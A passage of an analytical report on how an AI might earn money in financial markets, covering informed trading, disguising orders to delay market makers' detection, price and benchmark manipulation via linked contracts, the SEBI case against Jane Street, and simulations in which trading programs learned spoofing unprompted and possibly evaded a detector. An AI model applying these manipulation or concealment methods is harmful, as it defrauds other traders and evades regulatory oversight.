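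The individuals lost the equivalent of 2.2% of Taiwan's gross domestic product, or roughly $6 billion a year. Part of this went to brokers in commissions and to the government, which took 0.3% of every sale, and the rest went to other traders. A trader who had somehow captured the whole amount would have made about as much as a very successful hedge fund.

*The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (Barber and colleagues, 2014) tracked day traders, who buy and sell the same share on the same day, from 1992 to 2006. Day traders made up about 17% of trading, and there were about 450,000 of them in an average year. Of the 277,000 who day traded on more than a trivial scale, about 20% made money after costs, but many of those were just lucky. To find the skilled ones, the study ranked traders by their results in one year and measured how they did in the next. Only about 4,000, less than 1% of all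 day traders, reliably made a profit after costs.

The 500 highest-ranked traders went on to earn 0.38% a day after costs on their day trades, while traders with a record of losses went on to lose 0.29% a day. Knowing more than others is most profitable in shares that are hard to value and around company earnings announcements. The top traders did particularly well in these situations, and the losing traders did badly.

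*Learning fast or slow* also reports that Taiwan's day traders lost money as a group in each of the 15 years studied. Yet their share of trading stayed stable, so either the losers kept trading or new ones replaced them. This is the best evidence against the idea that a superior trader would soon run out of opponents. But the winners in that market were other people and institutions, and a much more capable AI might drive the losers out faster.

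### How market makers respond

A market maker cannot keep trading at a loss for years, as individuals may. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an explanation, published in 1971 under the name Bagehot, that a market maker survives only if it gains more from customers who trade because they need to than it loses to better-informed customers. Economists call these losses adverse selection, and a market maker can cover them by widening its spread.

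Glosten and Milgrom (1985) modeled this in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*. Customers arrive one at a time, and each may buy or sell one share, or leave. Some customers know what the share will turn out to be worth, but the market maker cannot tell which ones. Competition forces it to quote prices at which it expects to break even on each trade.

In their example, the share will turn out to be worth either $1 or $11. Suppose the chance of $11 is 30%, which makes the share worth $4 on average. The uninformed customers put values on it spread evenly between $0 and $8, depending on how much they need cash or want to invest. Glosten and Milgrom's equations then give these prices:

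| Share of customers who are informed | Bid | Ask | Spread | Uninformed customers willing to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.00 | $4.00 | $0.00 | 50% |
| 10% | $3.55 | $4.49 | $0.94 | 44% |
| 20% | $3.06 | $5.26 | $2.20 | 34% |
| 25% | $2.80 | $6.00 | $3.20 | 25% |
| 30% | $2.54 | None | None | 0% |

In the row for 25%, 200 of the 800 customers are informed. There is a 30% chance that the share is worth $11, in which case they all buy at $6 and the market maker loses $5 on each sale. Allowing for that 30% chance, the average loss is $300. Of the 600 uninformed customers, 150 buy, each paying $2 more than the share is worth on average, which brings in $300 and offsets the loss.

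Once more than about 26% of customers are informed, the dealer can't break even at any ask price. A higher ask reduces the loss on each informed buyer but drives away the uninformed buyers whose money covers that loss. Customers can still sell at $2.54, but nobody can buy. If the uninformed customers' valuations varied less, selling could stop too. Glosten and Milgrom note that a closed market tends to stay closed, because informed traders can no longer reveal what they know by trading.

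The market can still stay open, however many customers are informed, if some uninformed customers will pay more than the share could ever be worth. For example, if the share is equally likely to be worth $1 or $11 and some uninformed customers will pay up to $12, the market maker can break even. The market can also stay open if uninformed customers must trade at any price. So an AI could take more from people with urgent needs than from people who can wait or leave their money in an index fund.

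### Hiding among ordinary orders

An AI might avoid this response by disguising its orders. The informed trader in Kyle's model does this by hiding among noise traders, though its profit is still limited. But anonymity alone is not enough. Customers in Glosten and Milgrom's model are anonymous, and the market maker still widens its spread because it knows what proportion of them are informed. An AI would therefore have to conceal that this proportion had risen.

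Easley and O'Hara (1987) show in *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets* that the size of an order can also reveal that a trader is informed. Informed traders prefer to trade in large amounts, so a large order changes what others think the asset is worth. The AI could split its trades into small orders to avoid this, but the traders on the other side would still lose money to it.

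The more an AI took from market makers, the sooner they would notice. Suppose a market maker believes that 10% of its customers are informed and quotes $3.55 and $4.49, but an AI's orders have raised the true figure to 20%. The market maker loses an average of 42 cents per customer. If each customer traded a different, unrelated share with the same odds, the average loss would be two standard errors from zero after about 420 customers. If the AI had raised the figure only to 11%, the average loss would be about 4 cents, and the same test would need about 43,000 customers.

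The more patient AI would send a tenth as many orders per customer, but it would make about ten times as much money before its opponents could be confident that something was wrong. Hiding can therefore raise an AI's total profit considerably, but it slows down the earning, which is a problem for an AI that needs money quickly. A real market maker could also look at more than its average loss, such as whether prices kept rising after particular kinds of order.

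### AI against AI

So far the AI's opponents have been people and market makers with ordinary tools. In online discussions of AI takeover, sceptics often argue that other AIs would be the real obstacle. On this view, if 5,000 systems of similar ability are all looking for mispriced shares, the first to try to make its owner immensely rich will fail because the others have already taken the profits, and the owner would do best to buy an index fund.

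Kyle's model suggests how strong this effect could be. In the earlier example, one trader with perfect knowledge made $100,000. If ten traders have the same knowledge and compete, each trades more than would maximize the group's total profit, which falls to about $57,500 by the same calculation. With 5,000 traders, the total is about $2,800, or 57 cents each. If their research costs more than that, some will stop doing it, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

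The argument depends on rivals having the same insights at the same time, and the money to trade on them. Barucca and Morone (2025), in *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency*, expect cheap AI to push markets towards efficiency, making it harder for less able traders to profit. But they say that if only some traders can find the best strategies, those traders can make predictable profits until the others catch up.

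An AI far ahead of its rivals would thus keep the whole $100,000 in Kyle's example instead of 57 cents, but no more than that. Its rivals could limit its profits without matching its reasoning, either by inferring from prices that somebody had good news or by widening their spreads. The size of its lead therefore mainly affects how the profit is divided, and has much less effect on the total.

In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) tested what happens when AI traders learn in the same market. They simulated trading in ten American shares, including IBM and Coca-Cola, and used data on investors' holdings from 1982 to 2021 to set how strongly prices responded to buying. One, two or five AI traders learned by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that favours actions which earn more reward. In each period, every trader chose how to split its money between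 a single share and a safe asset. The traders could not borrow or sell short, and they had no information about how prices were set.

The study compared the AI traders with ideal traders who had the same public information and knew exactly how the market worked. The table gives approximate average returns per period, calculated from the study's results, with the ideal traders' returns in brackets. The columns show the AI traders' combined wealth as a percentage of the company's market value.

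| Number of AI traders | Wealth of 1% | Wealth of 5% | Wealth of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% (4.6%) | 1.3% (2.9%) | 0.0% (2.2%) |
| 2 | 3.4% (4.5%) | 1.6% (2.4%) | 0.9% (1.8%) |
| 5 | 3.3% (4.4%) | 0.1% (1.9%) | −1.8% (1.2%) |

Greater wealth hurt the AIs' profits as much as competition did. A lone AI with wealth equal to 10% of the company's value made no profit, because it had not learned to allow fully for its own effect on the price. Two AIs did slightly better than one with the same combined wealth, but five did much worse. At the highest level of wealth, the five lost money, though they could have avoided this by keeping all of it in the safe asset.

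Traders learning by trial and error have to experiment, and each experiment moves the price for everyone else. To measure this effect, Gufler and colleagues trained some AIs alongside ideal traders and others alongside AIs that were still learning, then had them all trade against the same AI opponents. The AIs trained alongside other learners earned up to 2.8% less per period than those trained alongside ideal traders.

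The study also gives some support to the idea that one very capable system could do well. A trader who knew the other AIs' strategies perfectly would have earned between 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points more per period than among ideal traders, because the weaker AIs left more profit available. The AIs that actually traded lost more from what they failed to learn than they could gain from their rivals' mistakes.

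These were small neural networks that began with no knowledge of markets. A modern AI system could read about price impact before placing its first order, and a trading firm would do most of its training on past data, where experiments cost nothing. Gufler and colleagues reply that firms still retrain their programs as markets change, and that past prices already reflect the effects of other firms' programs. They also warn more generally that tests on historical data assume prices would have been the same whatever the AI did. Such a test resembles the case of a single small trader, where the AI came fairly close to the ideal. The simulated traders also could not cooperate, because the signals they saw did not depend on anyone's past trades. AI traders that can react to one another may learn to collude and protect their profits.

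## Pushing a price and getting out again

An AI that could not earn enough by forecasting prices might instead try buying shares to push the price up and then selling them for more. But selling pushes the price back down.

Suppose a share trades at $10, and every 100,000 shares bought or sold move the price by $1, as in the earlier example of Kyle's model. A trader buys 100,000 shares in many small orders. The first shares cost about $10 and the last about $11, so the trader pays an average of $10.50, or $1,050,000 in total.

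If the price impact is permanent, the price stays at $11 until the trader starts to sell. The sales then push it back to $10, so the trader sells at an average of $10.50, the same as the average purchase price, and breaks even before costs. With a bid-ask spread of two cents, the trader loses a cent a share when buying and another when selling, or $2,000 in total, and also pays fees.

The result is worse if the impact fades. Other traders may realise that nothing about the company has changed and sell until the price is $10 again. The manipulator's own sales then take the price from $10 to $9, for an average of $9.50.

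| Impact that fades before the sale | Price when selling starts | Average sale price | Result before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $11.00 | $10.50 | $0 |
| One third | $10.67 | $10.17 | −$33,000 |
| All | $10.00 | $9.50 | −$100,000 |

In general, a trader who buys Q shares pays an average of λQ/2 above the starting price. If the impact has gone before the trader sells, the shares sell for an average of λQ/2 below the starting price. The trader therefore loses λQ on each share, or λQ² in all, so buying ten times as many shares loses a hundred times as much.

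In real markets, price impact partly fades. Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues studied more than 8 million large orders by institutional investors in American shares in *Slow Decay of Impact in Equity Markets* (2018). About two thirds of the peak impact remained at the end of the day, as in the middle row of the table, and about a third remained after about 50 days.

### When a round trip could pay

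In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004), Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl proved that if no round trip makes money on average, and the permanent price impact of a given trade size doesn't change over time, then that impact must be proportional to the size of the trade. Buying and selling the same amount must also have equal and opposite permanent effects on the price. The temporary part of the impact can take more general forms.

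To see why, suppose that permanent impact grew with the square root of an order's size, so that an order for 100,000 shares moved the price by $1 but an order for 4,000 moved it by 20 cents. A trader could buy 100,000 shares in 25 orders of 4,000. Each order would raise the price by 20 cents, and together they would take it from $10 to $15. Even if the trader paid the raised price on every order, the average cost would be $12.60 a share. The trader could then sell all 100,000 shares in a single order, which would lower the price by only $1, to $14. The profit would be at least $140,000, and the trader could repeat the process from the new price.

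A trader could also profit if selling moved the price less than buying. If purchases moved it by $1 per 100,000 shares and sales by only 50 cents, the round trip in the first example would earn $25,000. Huberman and Stanzl's theorem shows that if real markets offered such opportunities, somebody could repeat the trade for unlimited expected profit at very little risk. Such opportunities could still arise, but they should not last where many traders are looking for them.

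This makes the measurements of real price impact surprising at first sight, because they do follow a square root. For a large order that a trader carries out in pieces, the usual formula is

price change ≈ Yσ√(Q/V)

where σ is the share's typical daily price movement, V is the number of shares that trade in a day, and Y is a constant of about 1. Yuki Sato and Kiyoshi Kanazawa tested the formula on eight years of data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, covering every trading account and every heavily traded share. In *Does the Square-Root Price Impact Law Belong to the Strict Universal Scalings?* (2024), they found that the exponent was one half, within the margin of error, both for individual shares and for individual traders.

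The square-root law does not make the 25-order trick work, because it describes the total price effect of a large order after the trader has split it up. Twenty-five purchases in quick succession therefore move the price about as much as one purchase of the same total size. Much of that effect also fades, and Huberman and Stanzl's condition allows the fading part to follow a square root.

In *The "Double" Square-Root Law*, Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) used the Tokyo data to test whether uninformed orders move prices as much as informed ones. They built artificial large orders by shuffling the identities of the traders behind real orders, so that no single trader's information lay behind each one. The artificial orders followed the same law, which suggests that impact is mostly mechanical. If so, a manipulator could move a price for a while without having information or appearing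 to.

Moving a price far takes much more money. Take a large company whose shares typically move 2% in a day and trade $1 billion a day. By the formula, buying $10 million of them raises the price by about 0.2%, buying $100 million raises it by about 0.6%, and a 2% rise takes $1 billion. Small pushes are relatively cheap, which matters for a trader holding a contract that is very sensitive to the price.

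### The argument that manipulation deters itself

The legal scholars Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?* (1991) that a manipulator needs to raise the price by buying and then sell without lowering it by as much. There is usually no reason to expect both. If a purchase raises the price because others think the buyer knows something, a sale should lower it for the same reason. The manipulator also pays trading costs and risks a loss if bad news arrives.

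Fischel and Ross concluded that manipulation through genuine trades deters itself and that the law should not ban it. They thought a ban would also discourage useful trading, since only the trader's intent separates manipulative trades from legitimate ones. They did not extend this conclusion to fictitious trades, which they regarded as a kind of fraud.

Their argument is convincing for a trader who holds only the shares and faces a market where buying and selling have similar effects on the price. Economists have since described several situations in which one of those assumptions fails.

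Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale showed in *Stock-Price Manipulation* (1992) that a trader with no information can profit even when everyone else is rational, as long as the others think the trader might be informed. Suppose a share is worth $10, or $15 if another company is about to make a takeover bid. A large buyer appears, and investors think there is an even chance that the buyer knows of a bid, which makes the share worth $12.50 on average. A manipulator who bought 100,000 shares at an average of $11.50 and sold them at an average of $12 before the truth came out would make $50,000.

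Somebody has to sell to the manipulator for less than $12.50, perhaps to avoid the risk of waiting. Informed traders must also sometimes sell early, or the manipulator's later sale would reveal the scheme. Repeating the scheme makes it less effective. If investors learned that only one such buyer in ten knew of a bid, the share would rise to only $10.50. An AI with a strong forecasting record might do better than most, since others would have good reason to follow its purchases if they could recognise them, but every deceptive purchase would damage its reputation. Traders who buy merely because a price is rising would be even easier to exploit.

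In *Market Manipulation, Bubbles, Corners, and Short Squeezes* (1992), the economist Robert Jarrow showed that a large trader cannot make a riskless profit if the trader cannot corner the market and the price depends only on how many shares the trader holds now, not on the order in which the trader bought and sold them. In a corner, short sellers have to buy from the manipulator. If they owe 200,000 shares and can get only 100,000 from anyone else, they must buy the rest from the manipulator, who can set the price. The manipulator usually also ends up with many shares that nobody needs, and these lose value once the short sellers have paid.

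Volkswagen's shares went through something similar in October 2008. The carmaker Porsche disclosed that it controlled about 74% of Volkswagen through shares and options, and a German state held another 20%. Short sellers owed more shares than remained for sale, and the price rose from about €210 to more than €1,000 in two days. A German court acquitted two former Porsche executives of market manipulation in 2016. Corners can also fail. The Hunt brothers bought up much of the world's silver, but in January 1980 the New York exchange where they traded stopped accepting new purchases. The price fell from almost $50 an ounce to about $11 by late March, and the brothers lost more than $1 billion.

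A manipulator can also profit if a false price changes what a company does. Itay Goldstein and Alexander Guembel analysed this in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (2008). Suppose a trader sells 100,000 borrowed shares at an average of $9.50, which pushes the price from $10 to $9. The company's managers assume that investors know something bad about a planned expansion and cancel it. The expansion would have added $2 to the value of each share, so each share is now worth only $8. The trader buys the shares back as the price rises from $8 to $9, at an average of $8.50, and makes $100,000. If the managers had ignored the fall and the price had recovered to $10, the trader would have bought the shares back at an average of $10.50 and lost $100,000.

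This works only for sellers, because a buyer who tricked managers into a wasteful expansion would own shares in a company that had just become less valuable. The strategy also requires managers to learn more from the share price than from their own staff. That is more plausible when a decision depends on the outlook for a whole industry than when it depends on the cost of a factory.

### Profiting from a linked contract

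The most practical way around Fischel and Ross's argument is to profit from something other than the shares. The law professor Steve Thel raised this objection in *$850,000 in Six Minutes* (1994), noting that manipulators often hold derivatives as well. Jarrow's *Derivative Security Markets, Market Manipulation, and Option Pricing Theory* (1994) similarly gives an example of a market where manipulation becomes profitable only after a derivative is introduced.

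Suppose a trader holds a contract that pays out the rise in the share price, multiplied by N shares. It settles in cash at the market price on a fixed date, so the trader does not have to sell anything to collect. Just before settlement, the trader buys Q shares and pushes the price up by λQ. The contract then pays an extra λQN. In the worst case, the whole impact fades before the trader can sell the shares, and the round trip loses λQ². The overall gain is

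λQN − λQ² = λQ(N − Q)

which is positive whenever N is larger than Q. With a contract on 400,000 shares and the same λ as before, the results are:

| Shares bought | Rise in price | Gain on contract | Loss on shares | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| 200,000 | $2 | $800,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 300,000 | $3 | $1,200,000 | $900,000 | $300,000 |
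| 400,000 | $4 | $1,600,000 | $1,600,000 | $0 |

The trader profits most by buying N/2 shares, half as many as the contract covers, which earns λN²/4. The trader does not need to forecast anything or convince anyone that the company has become more valuable. For an option, N is the number of shares it covers multiplied by its delta.

The table assumes that the trader already has the contract, but buying contracts also moves their price. If each additional share covered raises the contract's price by μ, building the position costs an extra μN²/2. The scheme is then profitable only if μ is less than half of λ, which means the market for the contracts must be more than twice as deep as the market for the shares. If contracts on 100,000 shares moved the contract's price by 25 cents, this would add $200,000 to the cost of building the position in the example, half the profit. At 50 cents it would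 add $400,000 and wipe out the profit.

The two markets are also connected, because a firm that sells the contract will often buy shares to protect itself against a rise. Those purchases push up the share price before the manipulator has finished building the position. At settlement, the firm no longer needs the shares and may sell them just when the manipulator is trying to keep the price up.

Exchanges and regulators can make the scheme less profitable by limiting N. Because the best possible profit is proportional to N squared, halving the largest permitted position cuts that profit by three quarters. A manipulator could try to hide a larger position by spreading it across several accounts. An exchange can also settle contracts at an average of prices over half an hour or more, so that a manipulator must hold the price up for longer while other traders sell into the rise.

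If the people on the other side of the contract suspect that someone is pushing the price at settlement, they can charge more, trade less near the settlement date, or sell shares to push the price back. The scheme therefore works best against many small traders who watch the price but do not trade the underlying shares.

### The case against Jane Street

India's market for share-index options had many such traders. On 3 July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, accused the New York trading firm Jane Street of manipulating that market. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces SEBI's 105-page interim order, whose findings are preliminary.

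Most of the allegations concern Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares. SEBI's main example is 17 January 2024, when many options on the index expired. Bank shares had opened sharply lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. According to SEBI, Jane Street bought bank shares and futures (contracts to trade the shares later at a fixed price) that morning. At the same time, it sold call options and bought puts, which give their holder the right to sell at a fixed price. This options position was much larger and would gain if the index fell. Jane Street sold the shares and futures during the rest of the day.

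The dollar figures below use the exchange rate at the time of the order, about 85 rupees to the dollar. The size given for the option position is the value of shares that would have gained or lost the same amount.

| Market | 9:15 to 11:47 am | 11:49 am to 3:30 pm | Result for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank shares and futures | Bought 43.7 billion rupees ($515 million) | Sold 53.7 billion rupees ($633 million) | Lost 0.6 billion rupees ($7 million) |
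| Bank Nifty options | Added a bet on a fall worth 321 billion rupees ($3.8 billion) | Closed some positions and let others expire | Gained 7.3 billion rupees ($87 million) |

If SEBI is right, Jane Street moved prices to its advantage twice. Buying bank shares in the morning made puts cheaper and let the firm sell calls for more. Selling the shares later made both option positions more profitable. The options covered 7.3 times the value of the shares and futures bought that morning, and the gain on options was about 12 times the loss on shares and futures.

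Bank Nifty options also met the condition of being easier to trade than the underlying shares. Trading in the options that day was 353 times as large as trading in the 12 underlying shares, measured in the same way as the option position. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while only 4,675 traded all three of the index's largest shares. A trader could therefore build a huge option position with little effect on option prices, then move the index by trading in the much smaller share market.

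SEBI alleges that Jane Street followed this pattern on 15 days. It says that on three other days the firm traded heavily in the last hour or so to move the index's closing value, which determines what expiring options pay. On one of those days, 10 July 2024, the firm allegedly sold 28 billion rupees of shares and futures while holding options equivalent to a bet of 442 billion rupees on a fall. Across the 18 days, Jane Street made 44.7 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options and lost 2 billion on the shares and futures. SEBI says the firm did much the same with another index, the Nifty, on three days in May 2025, after the exchange had warned it in February to stop.

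SEBI ordered Jane Street to hand over 48.4 billion rupees, or $570 million by the conversion in Fortune (2025), as the unlawful gains from all 21 days. This sum counts all of the firm's profits on the relevant index options on those days, including any it would have made without moving the index, and does not subtract its losses on shares and futures. It therefore does not measure how much the alleged manipulation added to the firm's profits. SEBI chose the 18 Bank Nifty days mostly from the firm's 30 most profitable, so they show how much such a strategy might make on a good day, not an average one. Jane Street's total trading profit in India from January 2023 to March 2025 was 365 billion rupees, about $4.3 billion, most of which SEBI has not alleged to be unlawful.

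One piece of SEBI's evidence is weak. SEBI measured Jane Street's effect on prices by adding up the difference between the price of each of the firm's trades and the price of the trade just before. By this method, Jane Street's purchases on the morning of 17 January raised Bank Nifty by about 49,000 points, when the whole index stood at about 47,000, and everyone else's trades lowered it by slightly more. Such totals can grow large even when a price only bounces between the bid and the ask, so they show that Jane Street was willing to pay more than the last price, but not how far it moved the index.

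The repeated losses are better evidence. Jane Street lost money across the 15 days by buying shares in the morning and selling them by the close, and SEBI argues that these trades made no economic sense except to help its options positions. Jane Street had told SEBI in August 2024 that such trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta", that is, to reduce its exposure to movements in the index. Moneylife's *Jane Street Accused of Massively Rigging India's Derivatives Market; SEBI Orders Ban* (2025) reports that the firm disputed the findings when the order came out. In a message to its staff, the firm called the trades "basic index arbitrage trading".

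Arbitrage is a possible innocent explanation. If buyers push option prices so high that they imply a higher index than the shares do, a firm can sell the index through options, buy the cheaper shares, and profit when the two prices meet. But the two sides of a pure arbitrage would be about the same size, and by SEBI's figures the options position was 7.3 times as large as the share position. Most of the overall position was therefore a bet that the index would fall. Such a bet is legal on its own, so the case depends on whether Jane Street traded the shares to make that bet profitable.

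No court or tribunal has decided that. Jane Street deposited the money in July 2025, which ended its ban from the Indian market under the terms restated in SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025). In September 2025 the firm complained to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, that SEBI was withholding documents the firm needed for its defence. A year later, Jane Street told the tribunal that earlier investigations by the exchange and by SEBI had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). SEBI replied in October 2026 that the firm had enough material and should explain its trading instead (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026).

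On 9 December 2026, the tribunal directed SEBI to share some of the additional documents, according to Business Today's *Jane Street gets partial relief as SAT directs SEBI to share additional* (2026). Seventeen months after the order, the dispute was still about access to evidence.

The case shows that an AI would need money more than brilliance to carry out a linked-contract scheme. An ordinary trading program could do everything SEBI describes. But Jane Street backed its trades with Indian government bonds, holding an average of 153 billion rupees ($1.8 billion) of them in early 2025. A system starting with a few thousand dollars could not have built positions anywhere near as large. SEBI has also reduced the opportunity. Since October 2025, it has limited each trader's net position in index options to 50 billion rupees during the day, less than a sixth of what Jane Street allegedly added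 on the morning of 17 January. By the formula λN²/4, this limit would cut the greatest possible profit to about a fortieth.

Smaller versions of the scheme remain possible. In September 2026 SEBI acted against two related Indian companies that it says used futures trades to distort prices and profit from options. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reports that the companies targeted relatively small stocks that were harder to trade in large amounts.

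### Which shares get manipulated

American cases also tend to involve small companies. *Stock Market Manipulations* (2006), by Rajesh Aggarwal and Guojun Wu, covers 142 manipulation cases that the SEC pursued between January 1990 and October 2001. Nearly half involved shares that traded outside the main exchanges, in markets where companies had to disclose less. Shares with little trading were more likely to be manipulated. Most manipulators were people others might expect to be well informed, such as company insiders, brokers and large shareholders.

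That last finding fits Allen and Gale's theory, which Aggarwal and Wu extended by adding traders who look for signs that somebody else is informed. These traders help prices reflect the truth sooner in a market without manipulation, but when a manipulator may be present, they compete to buy the shares it wants to sell. A program that tries to detect informed buying from the pattern of orders could also end up buying from a manipulator, however good it is at finding patterns.

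Prices in these cases rose during the manipulation and fell afterwards. Trading was also heavier when the manipulators sold than when they bought, which makes it easier to sell without pushing the price down. Fischel and Ross doubted that a manipulator could count on this difference between buying and selling. But many of the schemes also used rumours or false statements to bring in buyers.

Targeting small companies limits the profit from each scheme. A manipulator who bought a tenth of a $20 million company for $2 million and sold it for an average of 50% more would make $1 million. Making $1 billion would take a thousand such schemes, each leaving trading records and angry investors. But Aggarwal and Wu could study only the cases the SEC had found, so their data cannot show how often someone manipulated a larger company's shares without being caught.

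## Deceptive orders and benchmark manipulation learned in simulation

Pushing a price up by buying shares takes a lot of money. A spoofer instead tries to move the price with orders that never trade, by misleading people who use the order book to predict prices. In simulated markets, programs have learned to do this without being instructed to deceive anyone.

### Why traders read the order book

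When offers to buy a share greatly outnumber offers to sell it, the price is more likely to rise, because some of the buyers may have good news and the offers to sell will probably run out first. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) measured how traders respond to such imbalances on the Nasdaq exchange. When the best bid for Apple had more than twice as many shares as the best ask, orders for immediate purchase arrived about once every two seconds. When the ask had more than twice as many as the bid, these orders arrived about once every 17 seconds. The orders were smaller in the first case but added up to nearly four times as many shares.

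A spoofer who owns shares can exploit this by placing large orders to buy more. These orders make demand look stronger than it is, so other traders raise their bids, and the spoofer sells to them and cancels the large orders. The 2020 paper *Market Manipulation*, by Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman, gives an example from a simulated market. Two versions of a trader each bought a share at 99,908. The version that then placed deceptive orders sold its share at 100,102, while the other sold at 100,044, so spoofing raised the profit from 136 to 194.

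The deceptive orders are real offers until the spoofer cancels them. If somebody accepts one first, the spoofer ends up with shares it did not want.

The gain on each share is also small. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used data on Microsoft shares from one day in 2012, when they cost about $30. A change from a balanced order book to a completely one-sided one predicted a price change of only about a quarter of a cent over the next second. At that rate, a spoofer would have to trade 400 million shares to make $1 million. The effect may be larger over longer periods, and a spoofer can also gain by getting an order filled sooner. Spoofing does seem to pay in some real markets. A 2013 study of the Korea Exchange, cited by Cartea and colleagues, found that spoofers made substantial extra profits and tended to choose more volatile shares in smaller companies.

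Traders could defend themselves from spoofing by ignoring the order book, but they would lose useful information. In Wang and Wellman's *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017), simulated traders could either learn from the book or ignore it. Learning from it was generally profitable when nobody was spoofing. Fewer traders did so when a spoofer was present, but in most versions of the market some continued, and the spoofer could still mislead them.

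### What makes spoofing attractive

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) examines when spoofing is the best choice for a trader who cares only about profit. It models the market as a small grid in which each square represents a different holding of two contracts. Prices are rising, so the trader tries to reach the square with the most contracts. It can buy or sell either contract, honestly or by spoofing, or wait. Most moves lose the trader one point, and reaching the goal earns one. A lack of willing sellers blocks one square, and spoofing shifts the block elsewhere. From one starting point, the trader needs two moves to reach the goal with spoofing and four without.

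The researchers calculated the best action in each square, assuming the trader knew the consequences of every move. Spoofing was among the best actions in most squares. When they deducted 4.53 points for spoofing instead of 1, to represent a fine, only honest actions remained optimal. Making spoofing unreliable worked less well. It was still among the best actions in several squares when it shifted the block only 10% of the time.

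In the model, the trader pays the fine every time, whereas a real spoofer pays only if caught. If the chance of being caught were one in ten, the fine would have to be about ten times as large to have the same effect on a trader who cared only about the average result.

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also simulated trading over 92-day periods of rising American share prices. Spoofing returned 7.68% on average, honest trading 6.85%, and holding the contracts 5.83%. Spoofing's advantage was small compared with the standard deviation of returns between periods, which was about 6 percentage points. The researchers also assumed that spoofing worked and chose a grid on which it could be optimal. Their model is therefore better evidence about what deters a spoofer than about how much one could earn.

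### A program that found spoofing by itself

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested whether a program trying only to make money would discover spoofing. The simulated market had 1,010 other traders. Of these, 500 traded on their own estimates of the share's value, 500 placed random orders around such estimates, and ten were fast traders who predicted price changes from imbalances in the order book.

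Byrd trained the program with reinforcement learning. Its inputs were a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it owned shares and whether it had orders waiting. It could buy immediately, offer to buy slightly below the current price, sell what it owned, cancel or renew its offers, or do nothing. Each action is ordinary on its own, but some sequences amount to spoofing. The reward was the program's profit in dollars, less a small charge for each message to the exchange. The program trained for ten simulated days, and Byrd then measured its results over ten more.

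For comparison, Byrd trained a restricted version that could not place waiting offers or cancel anything. He also trained a neural network on examples from a hand-written spoofer to score each sequence of 20 actions from 0 (normal) to 1 (spoofing). To discourage spoofing, he used this detector to reduce the reward for profits made during suspicious sequences, so that a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 would count as $100. He also tried a second method, which used the detector to make the program less likely to choose actions that would raise the score.

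| Version of the program | Average daily profit | Combined daily loss of the ten order-book readers | Detector's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | $405 | $14,000 | 0.00 |
| Unrestricted | $61,764 | $7.0 million | 0.76 |
| Reduced reward for suspicious profits | $19,987 | $786,000 | 0.07 |
| Suspicious actions less likely | $21,871 | $768,000 | 0.04 |

The combined losses are Byrd's per-trader averages multiplied by the number of traders. By this calculation, the unrestricted program kept less than 1% of what the order-book readers lost. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand other traders, who had no part in the scheme. Spoofing can therefore cause losses far larger than the spoofer's profit.

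The unrestricted program's profits rose and then fell as its deceptive orders grew. It made about $24,000 a day with orders for 750 shares, $121,000 with orders for 1,500, and $62,000 with orders for 2,500, the size used in the table. It also had rare but very large losses, which Byrd suspects occurred when other traders accepted its deceptive offers.

The experiment shows that a program can learn to manipulate a market without being told to, given only a reward for profit and a set of ordinary actions. US law, however, defines spoofing by the intention to cancel an order.

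Byrd concludes that the two corrected versions stayed profitable without learning to spoof. However, they made about 50 times as much as the restricted version, and the losses of traders who read the order book rose by about the same factor, so the programs may have found a milder way to mislead those traders, one the detector did not recognise. Byrd acknowledges that the method can prevent only what the detector recognises.

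The simulated profits are weak evidence about real markets, because the ten fast traders kept following the order book while losing an average of about $700,000 each per day. A real trading firm would have stopped or changed its program long before losing that much.

Cartea and colleagues looked for evidence in real order books that an algorithm could learn to spoof. They modelled a market maker that chooses between small and large orders on either side of the book. The market maker tries to maximise its profit while avoiding large holdings of shares, which could lose value. They proved that any algorithm that finds the best strategy will learn to spoof if it can tolerate some risk and certain other conditions hold. The main one is that offers to sell are more likely to trade than offers to buy when the book is full of buyers, and the reverse when it is full of sellers. All six Nasdaq stocks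 they tested, including Apple and Tesla, met this condition.

A market maker that strongly disliked holding shares would not spoof, because an accidental trade would be too costly. Spoofing also became less attractive as the bid-ask spread narrowed. For Intel and Cisco, the result holds only if a large order tilts the book almost every time. The model also counts some sequences as spoofing even though the market maker would be glad to have the large order filled, which is not deceptive in the usual sense. Most importantly, other traders in the model respond to the book the same way no matter how often the algorithm misleads them.

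### Learning to move a benchmark

A benchmark is a published figure, such as an interest rate or an average price, that contracts use to set payments. Moving a benchmark for profit is a version of the linked-contract scheme described earlier. Banks have done this, and American and British regulators fined six of them more than $5 billion for manipulating foreign exchange rates.

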